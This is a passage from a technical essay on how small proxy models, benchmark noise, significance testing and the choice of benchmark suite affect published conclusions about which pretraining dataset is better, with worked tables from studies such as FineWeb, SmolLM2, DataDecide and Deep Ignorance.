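where *a* measures how well learning from the training text also improves predictions on the test text, and *b* measures the damage from overshooting. A dataset with a larger *a* and a larger *b* than its rival wins at low learning rates and loses once η exceeds 2(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

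Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal. They tested this on 23 datasets, using larger models with settings tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at ordinary rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. They criticise DataDecide for using the same settings on every dataset, since its "true" ranking may depend on those settings.

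The criticism is fair, but the researchers acknowledge that their remedy, a tiny learning rate, ranks datasets mainly by how closely they resemble the test text. Their main test text came from the Pile, an open collection from 2020, and ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures or subsets of the Pile. The remedy also improved rankings on most of the benchmarks, but a developer whose goals the test text doesn't reflect would learn little from that resemblance.

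### What a proxy result licenses

If one dataset clearly beats another in a small model, that is a good reason to drop the worse one, provided the model scores well above chance on the benchmark. A lead of under a point is a reason to keep both datasets for a larger test. Wang and Kanamori measured seven repetition rates at three small model sizes, extrapolated how each rate's disadvantage changed with size, and kept the best three. On both medical and legal text, this shortlist included the rate that proved best at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best rate at 80 million parameters would have raised the loss by 0.85 and 2.49, respectively. Keeping the top three rates at 80 million also did worse than the extrapolated shortlist, so the trend across sizes provided information that results at a single size did not.

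DataDecide's 80% holds only for the range of sizes tested. Its target models are far smaller than the models most developers want to build, so the figure does not directly cover the step from 1 billion parameters to 70 billion. The FineWeb-Edu threshold is a rare case that has been checked across a larger gap in size. Hugging Face's small models did best on average with a threshold of 3, but the 8-billion-parameter models that Su and colleagues trained did equally well with 2 and 3. ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA moved in the same directions at both sizes, so the small models correctly predicted which benchmarks would gain and which would lose, but not which threshold would do best overall.

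## Telling a real reversal from noise

Many of the reversals so far rest on gaps of a point or two, and two models trained on the same data can differ by that much. Chance affects a benchmark score in three ways. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written. Training starts from random settings and uses the text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. A model's score also varies from one checkpoint to the next, so it depends on when training stops. A task-level reversal is real only if dataset A's lead on one benchmark and dataset B's lead on another are both too large to be explained by chance.

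### A limited set of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. Suppose a model would get a share *p* of the whole pool right. Its score on one question is then 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and *p*:

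standard error of an accuracy = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The variances of two independent scores add up, so for models A and B tested on *n* questions each

standard error of the difference = √((*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) / *n*)

Researchers usually call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by that much only 5% of the time.

Whether the reversal in the SmolLM2 ablations can be told from noise depends on the number of test questions. Ben Allal and colleagues followed FineWeb's evaluation, so they may have kept its limit of 1,000 questions per task. The table gives the standard errors for the gaps between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both with the full test sets and with that limit. The ARC row also assumes that the models scored about 70% on the Easy set and 41% on the Challenge set.

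| Benchmark | Gap in points | Standard error, all questions | Gap in standard errors | Standard error, 1,000 per task | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | FineWeb-Edu by 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ARC | FineWeb-Edu by 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| OpenBookQA | FineWeb-Edu by 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | DCLM by 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | DCLM by 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
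| PIQA | DCLM by 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

On all 10,042 HellaSwag questions, DCLM's lead is as clear as FineWeb-Edu's leads on MMLU and ARC, so the reversal is hard to dismiss as noise. With a limit of 1,000 questions, the same lead is only one standard error, and none of DCLM's three leads is statistically significant. The limit hardly affects MMLU because it applies to each subject separately.

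### Counting only the questions that separate two models

The formula for the difference assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. In practice both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones, so the table overstates the error. Suppose A alone is right on *b* questions and B alone is right on *c*. On every other question the models are both right or both wrong, which adds nothing to the gap. The gap is therefore (*b* − *c*) / *n*. If the models are equally good, each of the *b* + *c* disputed questions is a coin toss that adds 1 or subtracts 1, so *b* − *c* has a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). This gives

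paired standard error = √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

gap in standard errors = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Squaring the second quantity gives the statistic for a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites earlier researchers who preferred this test to the unpaired comparison.

On 1,000 HellaSwag questions, DCLM's lead of 2.2 points is 22 questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 200 questions, DCLM is right on 111 of them and the other model on 89. The standard error is then 1.4 points, and the lead is 1.6 standard errors. If exactly one is right on only 100 questions, the split is 61 to 39, the standard error is 1.0 points, and the lead is significant at 2.2 standard errors. Telling which case applies requires the models' answers to each question, because their accuracies don't show how often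 they disagree.

Miller also turns the calculation round to ask how many questions a comparison needs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap δ,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²

where *v* is the variance of the per-question difference, roughly the share of questions on which the models disagree. With *v* at 1/9, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, a gap of 2 points takes about 3,900 and a gap of 1 point about 15,700, more than MMLU has.

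Small benchmarks often miss real improvements. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a test with 500 questions, the size of OpenBookQA, had about a 25% chance of detecting a real improvement. With 2,000 questions, the chance was nearly 80%.

All these formulas also assume the questions are independent. Reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found the standard error that accounts for this grouping was about three times the one that assumes independence. On RACE, the reading benchmark that Su and colleagues used, it was only 1.1 times as large.

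### Training the same model again

A data ablation is meant to compare datasets, but a paired test compares only two trained models, and training again on the same data would give a different model. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* by training ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation across the ten was 0.21 points on HellaSwag and 0.80 on ARC-Challenge, around half the standard errors from question sampling. This is partly because all ten models answered the same questions, so none could score higher by getting an easier set. Madaan and colleagues argue that the standard deviation across training runs is closer to what a comparison of two data mixes needs.

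Their ten models also read the text in the same order, but this probably has little effect on the measured noise, because changing the starting point alone is enough to change the course of training, as is changing the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models for each of three conditions and found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the starting point varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

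Other settings are noisier. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores for their 1-billion-parameter models varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the variation between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar from question sampling.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) shows how this noise affects a table of benchmark scores. A 1.6-billion-parameter model that had finished 90% of its training on DCLM completed the last 10% three times, each time with different text from the same dataset. Two of the three runs scored as follows.

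| Benchmark | Run 1 | Run 2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.1 | 36.2 | Run 2 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | 73.9 | Run 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.7 | 43.4 | Run 2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 63.1 | Run 1 |
| HellaSwag | 66.7 | 67.5 | Run 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.0 | 46.2 | Run 2 |
| PIQA | 74.3 | 74.2 | Run 1 |
| SocialIQA | 54.2 | 53.2 | Run 1 |
| WinoGrande | 62.0 | 62.0 | Tie |
| TruthfulQA | 35.2 | 35.5 | Run 2 |
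| *Mean* | 55.7 | 55.5 | Run 1 |

The largest gap is 1.7 points, on CommonsenseQA, while the means differ by 0.2. If the columns had been labeled as two different datasets, a reader might have concluded that one was better for everyday concepts and the other for following a narrative. Three full runs from scratch would probably have differed more, since these runs shared nine tenths of their training.

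In the SmolLM2 table, the 40/60 mix scored below both of its ingredients on three benchmarks, which hints at noise on the same scale. If a mix's score were the weighted average of its ingredients' scores, this one would have reached 55.1 on ARC, 41.2 on OpenBookQA and 76.6 on PIQA. It fell short by 1.9, 2.2 and 0.9 points. On MMLU, which has by far the most questions, it was within 0.2 points of the expected score. Because the shortfalls appear mainly on small tests, they look more like noise of a point or more than a real interaction between the datasets. However, the 60/40 mix scored 1.2 points above expectation on HellaSwag, so either noise isn't the only possible explanation or the HellaSwag test was small too.

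The published scores may already be averages. A score of 41.9% on 500 OpenBookQA questions would mean 209.5 correct answers. A single run can't produce that, but an average of two runs can, and FineWeb's ablations average two runs.

The direct way to check whether a difference is noise is to repeat the whole experiment. *ReScraper* (2026), which introduces a system for extracting and cleaning web text, trained 400-million-parameter models with five seeds on its own corpus and five on a rival one, UltraX. The ReScraper models averaged 0.154 on CORE, DCLM's aggregate score, and the UltraX models averaged 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The worst ReScraper run beat the best UltraX run, and the gap between the means is more than five standard errors. Because of the cost, the team repeated training only at its smallest model size.

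Repeats can also show which parts of a result are stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short warm-up on artificial text before ordinary pretraining, using three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The warm-up raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, and it raised the HellaSwag score in every run. Its effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss.

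### Checkpoint noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

Few teams can train five models per dataset, but every training run produces checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. A team that stopped training slightly earlier or later would have reported a different score.

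To see whether this wobble could stand in for the noise between runs, they trained 20 more models of that size, ten with different starting points and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that wobbled more between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting points and 0.86 for data order. An R² of 1 would mean that one kind of noise predicts the other perfectly. They therefore define the two quantities this way:

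noise = standard deviation of one model's last *n* checkpoint scores / mean of those scores

signal = (highest score − lowest score among the models) / mean score of the models

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Dividing by the means lets researchers compare accuracy with measures on other scales. MMLU and CommonsenseQA had almost equal signals across models trained on different data, at 0.054 and 0.056, but MMLU's noise was 0.004 and CommonsenseQA's was 0.01. Their ratios are about 13.5 and 5.6, so the same spread between datasets is much easier to trust on MMLU.

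The study covered 30 benchmarks and 465 models. On the standard question-answering benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio in small DataDecide models had a correlation of 0.79 with their decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with decision accuracy.

The ratio describes a benchmark and a whole group of datasets, so it is less informative about any one pair. Its signal is the distance between the best and worst datasets, which one very bad dataset can enlarge. Even when the ratio is fairly high, the benchmark can't reliably separate datasets that score close together. The ratio for ARC-Challenge at 1 billion parameters was 6.6, but if 25 datasets were evenly spaced over that range, neighbours would be only about a quarter of a noise unit apart.

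Adding questions helps less than the standard-error formula suggests, because it reduces the noise from the choice of questions but leaves the random variation between training runs. Heineman and colleagues found that gains in the ratio slowed for some benchmarks after about 1,000 questions, and that a sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions gave better decisions than all of MMLU. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on leaderboards for AI agents. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, because much of the uncertainty came from the software that connects each model to its tools.

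### Reducing the noise

The remedy that takes the least extra compute is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both small and large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. It rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag but fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on PIQA. Averaging checkpoints reduces the variation within a run, but it can't correct a run whose scores were high by chance from the start.

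Another remedy is to drop noisy subtasks. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, best first. With 16 of the 57 subjects, the ratio was higher than for the full test and decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. They suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of bad questions, since ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. That evidence is weak, because about seven would be expected by chance. Dropping subjects also changes what the test measures, so the 16-subject version may favour different training data. If a team picks the subjects using the datasets it is comparing, the result is no longer a neutral test.

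Changing the metric has the largest effect. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 log-probability of the right answer divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better. Like answer probability, it ignores the wrong answers. The table compares accuracy with bits per byte. The ratio is for 1-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy is for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the larger models' results.

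| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

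Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same score for small and large models, so the 95.3% for HellaSwag appears to mean that a small model's bits per byte predicts a large model's bits per byte. A developer who cares about the large model's accuracy on the benchmark has to check separately whether the small model's bits per byte predicts that too.

Developers have started to use these remedies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a signal-to-noise analysis of the benchmarks used during development. The team replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could. It removed BoolQ because models kept switching between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no". It also dropped CruxEval, a noisy test of predicting what code does, from the programming average. For models under about 1 billion parameters,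 the team used bits per byte.

### How many reversals chance produces

If two datasets are equally good and a team compares them on ten independent benchmarks without ties, each benchmark is a coin toss. One dataset wins all ten with probability 2 / 2¹⁰, or 0.2%, so a reversal appears the other 99.8% of the time. In 89% of cases, each dataset wins at least three. Each dataset winning some of the benchmarks is therefore no evidence that the two have different strengths.

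Testing each gap for significance helps, but the number of tests matters. At the 5% level, each benchmark has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so ten benchmarks produce 0.5 on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. A false reversal in which both leads look significant is rarer. Each dataset has a 2.5% chance of a false lead on any benchmark, so the probability that both get at least one is

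1 − 2 × 0.975¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰ = 4.6%

That standard is reasonable for one pair of datasets, but across DataDecide's 300 pairs it would still yield about 14 false reversals if all 25 datasets were equally good. Real benchmarks are not independent, and a run that comes out well may do so on several of them at once, which makes chance reversals somewhat rarer than these figures.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With six benchmarks, a gap must exceed about 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.96. On the full test sets, SmolLM2's leads on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag all pass by the unpaired formula. With 1,000 questions per task, its MMLU lead passes, its ARC lead barely passes, and every DCLM lead fails. Noise between training runs would make all these results less certain.

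Comparing results with other studies is a check that needs no extra training. This table adds the leads, in points, from the filter experiment by Wettig and colleagues to the earlier comparison with Nezhurina and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Ben Allal and colleagues | Nezhurina and colleagues | Wettig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | FineWeb-Edu by 4.0 | FineWeb-Edu by 2.5 | FineWeb-Edu by 1.5 |
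| HellaSwag | DCLM by 2.2 | DCLM by 4 | DCLM by 3.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | DCLM by 3.9 | DCLM by 24 | DCLM by 3.2 |
| MMLU | FineWeb-Edu by 2.0 | DCLM by 8 | FineWeb-Edu by 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | FineWeb-Edu by 1.1 | FineWeb-Edu by 3 | DCLM by 0.6 |
| PIQA | DCLM by 0.7 | FineWeb-Edu by 1 | DCLM by 0.6 |

The winning dataset differs between studies on OpenBookQA and PIQA, the two benchmarks where the SmolLM2 gap was below one standard error. It also differs on MMLU, though probably because of the question format. ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA each have the same winner in all three studies. That agreement alone would be weak evidence, since three studies would agree on a given benchmark one time in four by chance, but all nine leads are at least 1.5 points. FineWeb-Edu's advantage on ARC and DCLM's on HellaSwag are therefore very likely real, even though the SmolLM2 team tested HellaSwag on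 only 1,000 questions.

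## How the benchmark suite shapes published conclusions about data

A team can measure every score difference between datasets carefully and still publish a misleading ranking, because the order might reverse on benchmarks the team didn't run. Papers that introduce a dataset usually lead with one average over benchmarks that the same team chose, and many readers look only at that average.

### What the selection rules leave out

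Penedo and colleagues set three conditions for the benchmarks in FineWeb's suite. Scores had to vary little between models trained on different random samples of the same dataset, rise steadily or almost steadily during training, and be above chance for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. These conditions suit an experiment meant to detect effects of about one point, but a benchmark can meet all three without measuring a skill that matters to the people who will use the model.

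The first condition excludes tests on which a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as yes/no questions. The second excludes skills that appear late, such as choosing the right letter on multiple-choice MMLU. The third excludes most mathematics and programming. Tests on long documents were also impossible because FineWeb's test models read at most 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time.

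The third condition is not neutral between datasets, because whether a benchmark gives scores above chance depends on the training data as well as on the size of the model. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each of several datasets. The model trained on DCLM solved 2% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and 1% of the programming tasks in MBPP, and the model trained on C4 solved 2% and none. A model of the same size trained on MixtureVitae, the team's own openly licensed dataset, which includes a large amount of synthetic instructions and worked maths, solved 53% and 38%. A team that had tried only web text would probably drop both tests as useless at this size, although they could have shown what web text lacks.

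### Tuning on the aggregate

FineWeb used the same benchmark suite to choose filters and to evaluate the finished dataset. It first collected over 50 statistics about web pages, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, and compared them between a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot. Setting thresholds where the two versions differed gave 16 candidate filters, and FineWeb kept the three that raised the aggregate score most. It then compared the finished dataset with ten other public datasets on the same aggregate score and cited the good result as support for its design choices.

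When the same suite is used to choose filters and to judge them, a filter can look good by luck. The 16 candidates ended within 0.9 points of each other. Sixteen random draws from a normal distribution span about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so if the aggregate score had a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs, filters with no effect would have produced about the same spread. The best three would then have looked about 0.34 points better than they were. Retraining with the chosen filters removes this error, and Penedo and colleagues did so, first with the three filters combined and later on 350 billion tokens.

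Retraining doesn't solve the other problem: the filters suit these eight benchmarks. The team had adopted most of C4's rules to close a gap on HellaSwag, one of the least noisy tests in the suite, whereas the makers of C4 had mostly written their rules by looking at pages. The final comparison therefore set a dataset tuned on the suite against datasets most of which were not. FineWeb may still be the better dataset, since removing adverts and keyword lists ought to help with almost any task, but its lead on this suite probably overstates its lead on others. Hugging Face's choice of threshold for FineWeb-Edu has the same weakness.

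The usual mathematical statement of the problem shows why "best" has no meaning without a test. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of methods for choosing how much of each source to use, write the best mix as

*k*\* = the mix *k* with the lowest *L*(θ(*k*))

where θ(*k*) is the model trained on mix *k*, and *L* is its loss on a chosen validation set. Changing the validation set changes *L*, and so can change *k*\*. Chen and colleagues list poor transfer as one of the main obstacles in their field. A mix that works well for one objective, model or validation set often stops working for another.

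### Keeping some benchmarks out of reach

Machine-learning researchers normally deal with this by holding out some benchmarks. Raoof and colleagues, who used z-scores to choose training data for agents, made all their choices on three benchmarks and didn't use five others until the pipeline was finished. The table compares their final 32-billion-parameter model with Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the strongest earlier model with open training data. Both started from the same base model.

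| Benchmark | Used for tuning | OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Yes | 54.0 | 41.9 | +12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | Yes | 26.2 | 25.1 | +1.1 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | No | 32.4 | 24.9 | +7.5 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | No | 85.9 | 69.1 | +16.8 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | No | 47.8 | 62.6 | −14.8 |
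| GAIA (general assistance) | No | 23.6 | 22.3 | +1.3 |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | No | 44.0 | 40.7 | +3.3 |
| *Mean* | | 44.8 | 40.9 | +3.9 |

The overall winner leads by 6.6 points on the two benchmarks used for tuning and by 2.8 on the five held back. Tuning may explain some of that drop, but without MedAgentBench the held-back lead would be 7.2, larger than the lead on the tuning benchmarks. The result that matters for a buyer is the winner's deficit of nearly 15 points on MedAgentBench, which tests work with medical records, and the average does not show it.

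Held-out tests also can't correct for a tuning set that gives too much weight to one kind of task. One of the three tuning benchmarks, TBLite, is a set of 100 tasks that the team designed as a quick stand-in for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Since the team averaged the three z-scores equally, command-line work received two thirds of the weight. This affected the choice of teacher, the model whose recorded work the trainee imitates. GLM 4.7 had a higher average z-score than Kimi K2.5, 0.73 to 0.66, but Kimi K2.5 led on the average of the raw scores, 18.59 to 18.16, because its data was 5.3 points better for fixing software bugs. If the two command-line tests are counted as one, z-scores recalculated from the five published rows put Kimi K2.5 ahead, 0.70 to 0.50. The paper's broader finding, that the strongest model need not be the best teacher, doesn't depend on this weighting, since GPT-5.3-Codex was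 the strongest of the five models on these benchmarks and the worst teacher on both averages.

### Averages weighted by question count

FineInstructions is a dataset that consists entirely of instructions and answers. Small models generate them by fitting about 18 million templates, taken from real users' queries, to web pages. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on it and on rival datasets made from the same pages. Their main test was MixEval, which has 4,000 questions selected from 19 benchmarks so that scores agree with human judgements of models. The model being tested writes out its answer, and a stronger model marks it.

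With a corpus of 23 billion tokens, FineInstructions scored 31.7 overall, compared with 19.8 for Instruction Pre-Training (IPT), an earlier method for turning web pages into exercises, and 17.8 for ordinary pretraining. The published scores for individual benchmarks average to these totals only if each benchmark is weighted by its number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | FineInstructions | IPT | Effect on the overall lead |
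|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1,328 | 13.2 | 6.7 | +2.2 |
| MMLU | 681 | 47.0 | 28.0 | +3.2 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 473 | 33.2 | 11.9 | +2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 308 | 43.5 | 29.2 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 202 | 48.0 | 26.2 | +1.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 115 | 22.8 | 40.2 | −0.5 |
| The other 13 | 893 | | | +2.3 |
| *Overall* | 4,000 | 31.7 | 19.8 | +11.9 |

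TriviaQA gets a third of the weight and BIG-Bench Hard under 3%, so a 17.4-point loss on BIG-Bench Hard's reasoning tasks lowers the overall score by half a point. With 115 questions, that loss is about 2.9 standard errors, which would be convincing for a single planned comparison but is borderline when searching through 19 benchmarks. IPT also beat ordinary pretraining by 30 points on BIG-Bench Hard. The model that writes IPT's exercises was trained on academic question sets, and many BIG-Bench Hard tasks require a short answer in a fixed form, so the model trained with IPT may have learned that form from the exercises.

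FineInstructions still leads by 10.6 points when each of the 14 benchmarks with at least 40 questions counts equally, so its overall win doesn't depend on the weighting. A bigger worry is that the test favours question-and-answer data. On the larger corpus of 300 billion tokens, the model given ordinary pretraining scored 23.7% on MixEval's HellaSwag questions and 20.9% on its ARC questions, which is no better than guessing. Models of that size usually reach about 60% on HellaSwag in cloze format. The ordinary model probably knew more than it could express in written answers, and some of FineInstructions' lead must come from its model having practised answering questions.

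Patel and colleagues avoided cloze tests for the opposite reason. A model trained on instructions gives long answers and assigns low probability to short ones, so cloze scores would understate its ability. They also accept that ordinary pretraining would probably produce a model that predicts text better. Their suite fits a model meant to answer users directly after pretraining, but it provides little evidence about a model that will go through instruction training anyway.

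One result did change with model size. On MT-Bench-101, where a stronger model grades replies to everyday requests out of 10, FineInstructions beat ordinary pretraining 3.9 to 3.5 at 1.8 billion parameters. At 7 billion, ordinary pretraining led 4.4 to 4.3.

### Large gains, dead weight and missing skills

A large gain on one benchmark can also account for much of a dataset's lead in an equally weighted mean. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had a small model rewrite web pages as tables, maths problems, FAQs and tutorials. The table version of their dataset, FinePhrase, averaged 17.18 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.77 for DCLM. In an earlier experiment, rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.72 points. A gain of that size adds 1.56 points to a 12-benchmark mean, nearly half of FinePhrase's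 lead. In the same experiment, the HellaSwag score fell from 9.25 to 7.66 (apparently after correction for guessing), and the PIQA score also fell. The table format ends each page with a question and an answer drawn from the table, which is similar to a reading test. Niklaus and colleagues warn readers to separate general data quality from what they call "benchmark-format alignment".

A benchmark on which all models score near chance adds only noise to a comparison of training data. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide whether to drop, keep or rewrite each passage of web text. At 7 billion parameters, models trained on the resulting data averaged 47.66 over 11 benchmarks, against 44.79 for models trained on the raw text. Raw text won only on CommonsenseQA, by 21.76 to 19.98, but guessing gives 20%, and every method at every model size scored between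 19% and 22%. FineWeb's third condition, that models score above chance, would rightly have excluded CommonsenseQA from this suite. FineWeb's own suite included it because small models score well above chance on it in cloze format.

Leaving a test out can hurt the dataset that a paper promotes. In Nguyen and colleagues' average of ten tasks, MixtureVitae beat the other openly licensed datasets and came close to FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. It trailed Comma-0.1, its closest openly licensed rival, only on LAMBADA. The average included no mathematics or code tasks, where MixtureVitae had its largest advantage, and the team reported those results in a separate table. The suite also lacked CommonsenseQA, which raises MixtureVitae three places in the ranking by Nezhurina and colleagues.

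The team's own ablation also gave opposite results on two benchmarks. Removing the instruction and maths data cut the GSM8K score from 47% to 3%, as expected, but raised the score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, from 14% to 19%. The model seems to have learned to solve exercises from the instruction data without learning to follow instructions, at least at 100 billion training tokens. MixtureVitae's lead on MMLU also needs careful interpretation, because most of its rivals stayed near chance on that test and its training data includes a collection of tasks that the team had recast in multiple-choice format.

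### When the filter removes dangerous knowledge

Some developers filter out training text that could help someone build a weapon, and then have to show that the model has not become worse at other things. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities, which it tested mainly with MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

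Such a suite is good at detecting broad damage, so its result makes broad damage unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about narrow losses, which a narrow filter would be expected to cause. PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA contain household tips, everyday scenes and passages from novels. A faulty biology filter that removed half of all legitimate medical text might not lower the scores on any of the three.

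MMLU does cover biology and medicine, but the eight of its 57 subjects that do so (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, high school biology, medical genetics, professional medicine and virology) hold only 1,599 of its 14,042 questions. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, then by the formula for the number of questions a comparison needs, the full test can reliably detect a loss of about 1.1 points. If the whole loss fell on those eight subjects, their score would have to drop by 9.3 points to be detectable in the total. Scoring the same 1,599 answers separately would make a drop of 3.1 points detectable, with no extra testing. A single subject has too few questions to detect even a 3.1-point drop. Virology has 200 questions, and losing 10 points on it would lower the MMLU score by 0.14 points.

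Some losses from filtering training data would not show up in any subject score. An exam question about viruses does not test whether a model can help a doctor interpret unusual symptoms, summarise a paper on vaccine trials or plan safe storage for samples. A general average can hide large differences too. MixtureVitae's model and DCLM's were close on ten general tasks, but MixtureVitae's solved 53% of the GSM8K problems and DCLM's solved 2%. A filter could cause a loss of that size without lowering scores on a suite that doesn't test for the ability.

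Model size matters too, since a score already near chance cannot fall much. A 7-billion-parameter model can do little advanced biology with or without the filter, so a test at that size can't show how much the filter would lower the score of a model that can. If both models train for the same number of tokens, the filtered one trains on other pages in place of those removed, and the extra everyday text may offset a loss by raising its scores on other benchmarks.

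A more informative test would begin with the subjects closest to the removed text, where unintended losses are most likely, and include the margin of error for each score. The developer would also state in advance how large a loss is acceptable. Two models can differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. On PIQA, the margin of error for a difference between two models is nearly 3 points, so a 2-point loss could be reported as "no change".

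The team could also run a positive control by training one more model with all biology text removed and checking that its suite detects the damage. If it doesn't, finding no damage from the real filter is weak evidence that the filter is harmless. For a filter aimed at computer attacks, the closest subjects would be secure programming and finding bugs, which none of the four general tests cover.

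### A reporting procedure

The following steps would make most of these reversals visible. Much of what they ask for is already common practice in some teams.

1. **Fix the suite and its weights before training.** Write down the benchmarks, question formats, weights and the smallest difference that would change the decision. Keep at least a few benchmarks out of all tuning, as Raoof and colleagues did. If a benchmark joins later, say so and give the average with and without it.
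2. **Publish every difference with its error.** Give the number of questions and the chance level for each benchmark, and estimate the variation between training runs. Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models with different seeds at four sizes. The runs varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, and the gain from synthetic data was 4.71 to 5.23.
3. **Drop each benchmark in turn** and report whether the winner changes.
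4. **Repeat the comparison in a second question format and at a second model size.**
5. **Tie the weights to the intended use**, and say at what weights the decision would change.

Huang and colleagues published enough scores to apply the second and third steps to ReWire, a method in which a language model rewrites and expands web pages. The table compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on ReWire's output with one trained on the raw text. The standard errors assume that the two models' mistakes are unrelated and that the scores come from full test sets, which for RACE means 1,045 questions.

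| Benchmark | ReWire's lead over raw text | Standard error | ReWire's lead in the mean without this benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +4.24 | 1.9 | −0.19 |
| ARC-Easy | +2.62 | 1.4 | −0.03 |
| SciQ (science questions) | +2.30 | 1.8 | 0.00 |
| MMLU | +1.96 | 0.6 | +0.03 |
| OpenBookQA | +1.53 | 3.0 | +0.08 |
| WinoGrande | +1.39 | 2.0 | +0.09 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.60 | 1.7 | +0.29 |
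| RACE | −0.77 | 2.0 | +0.31 |
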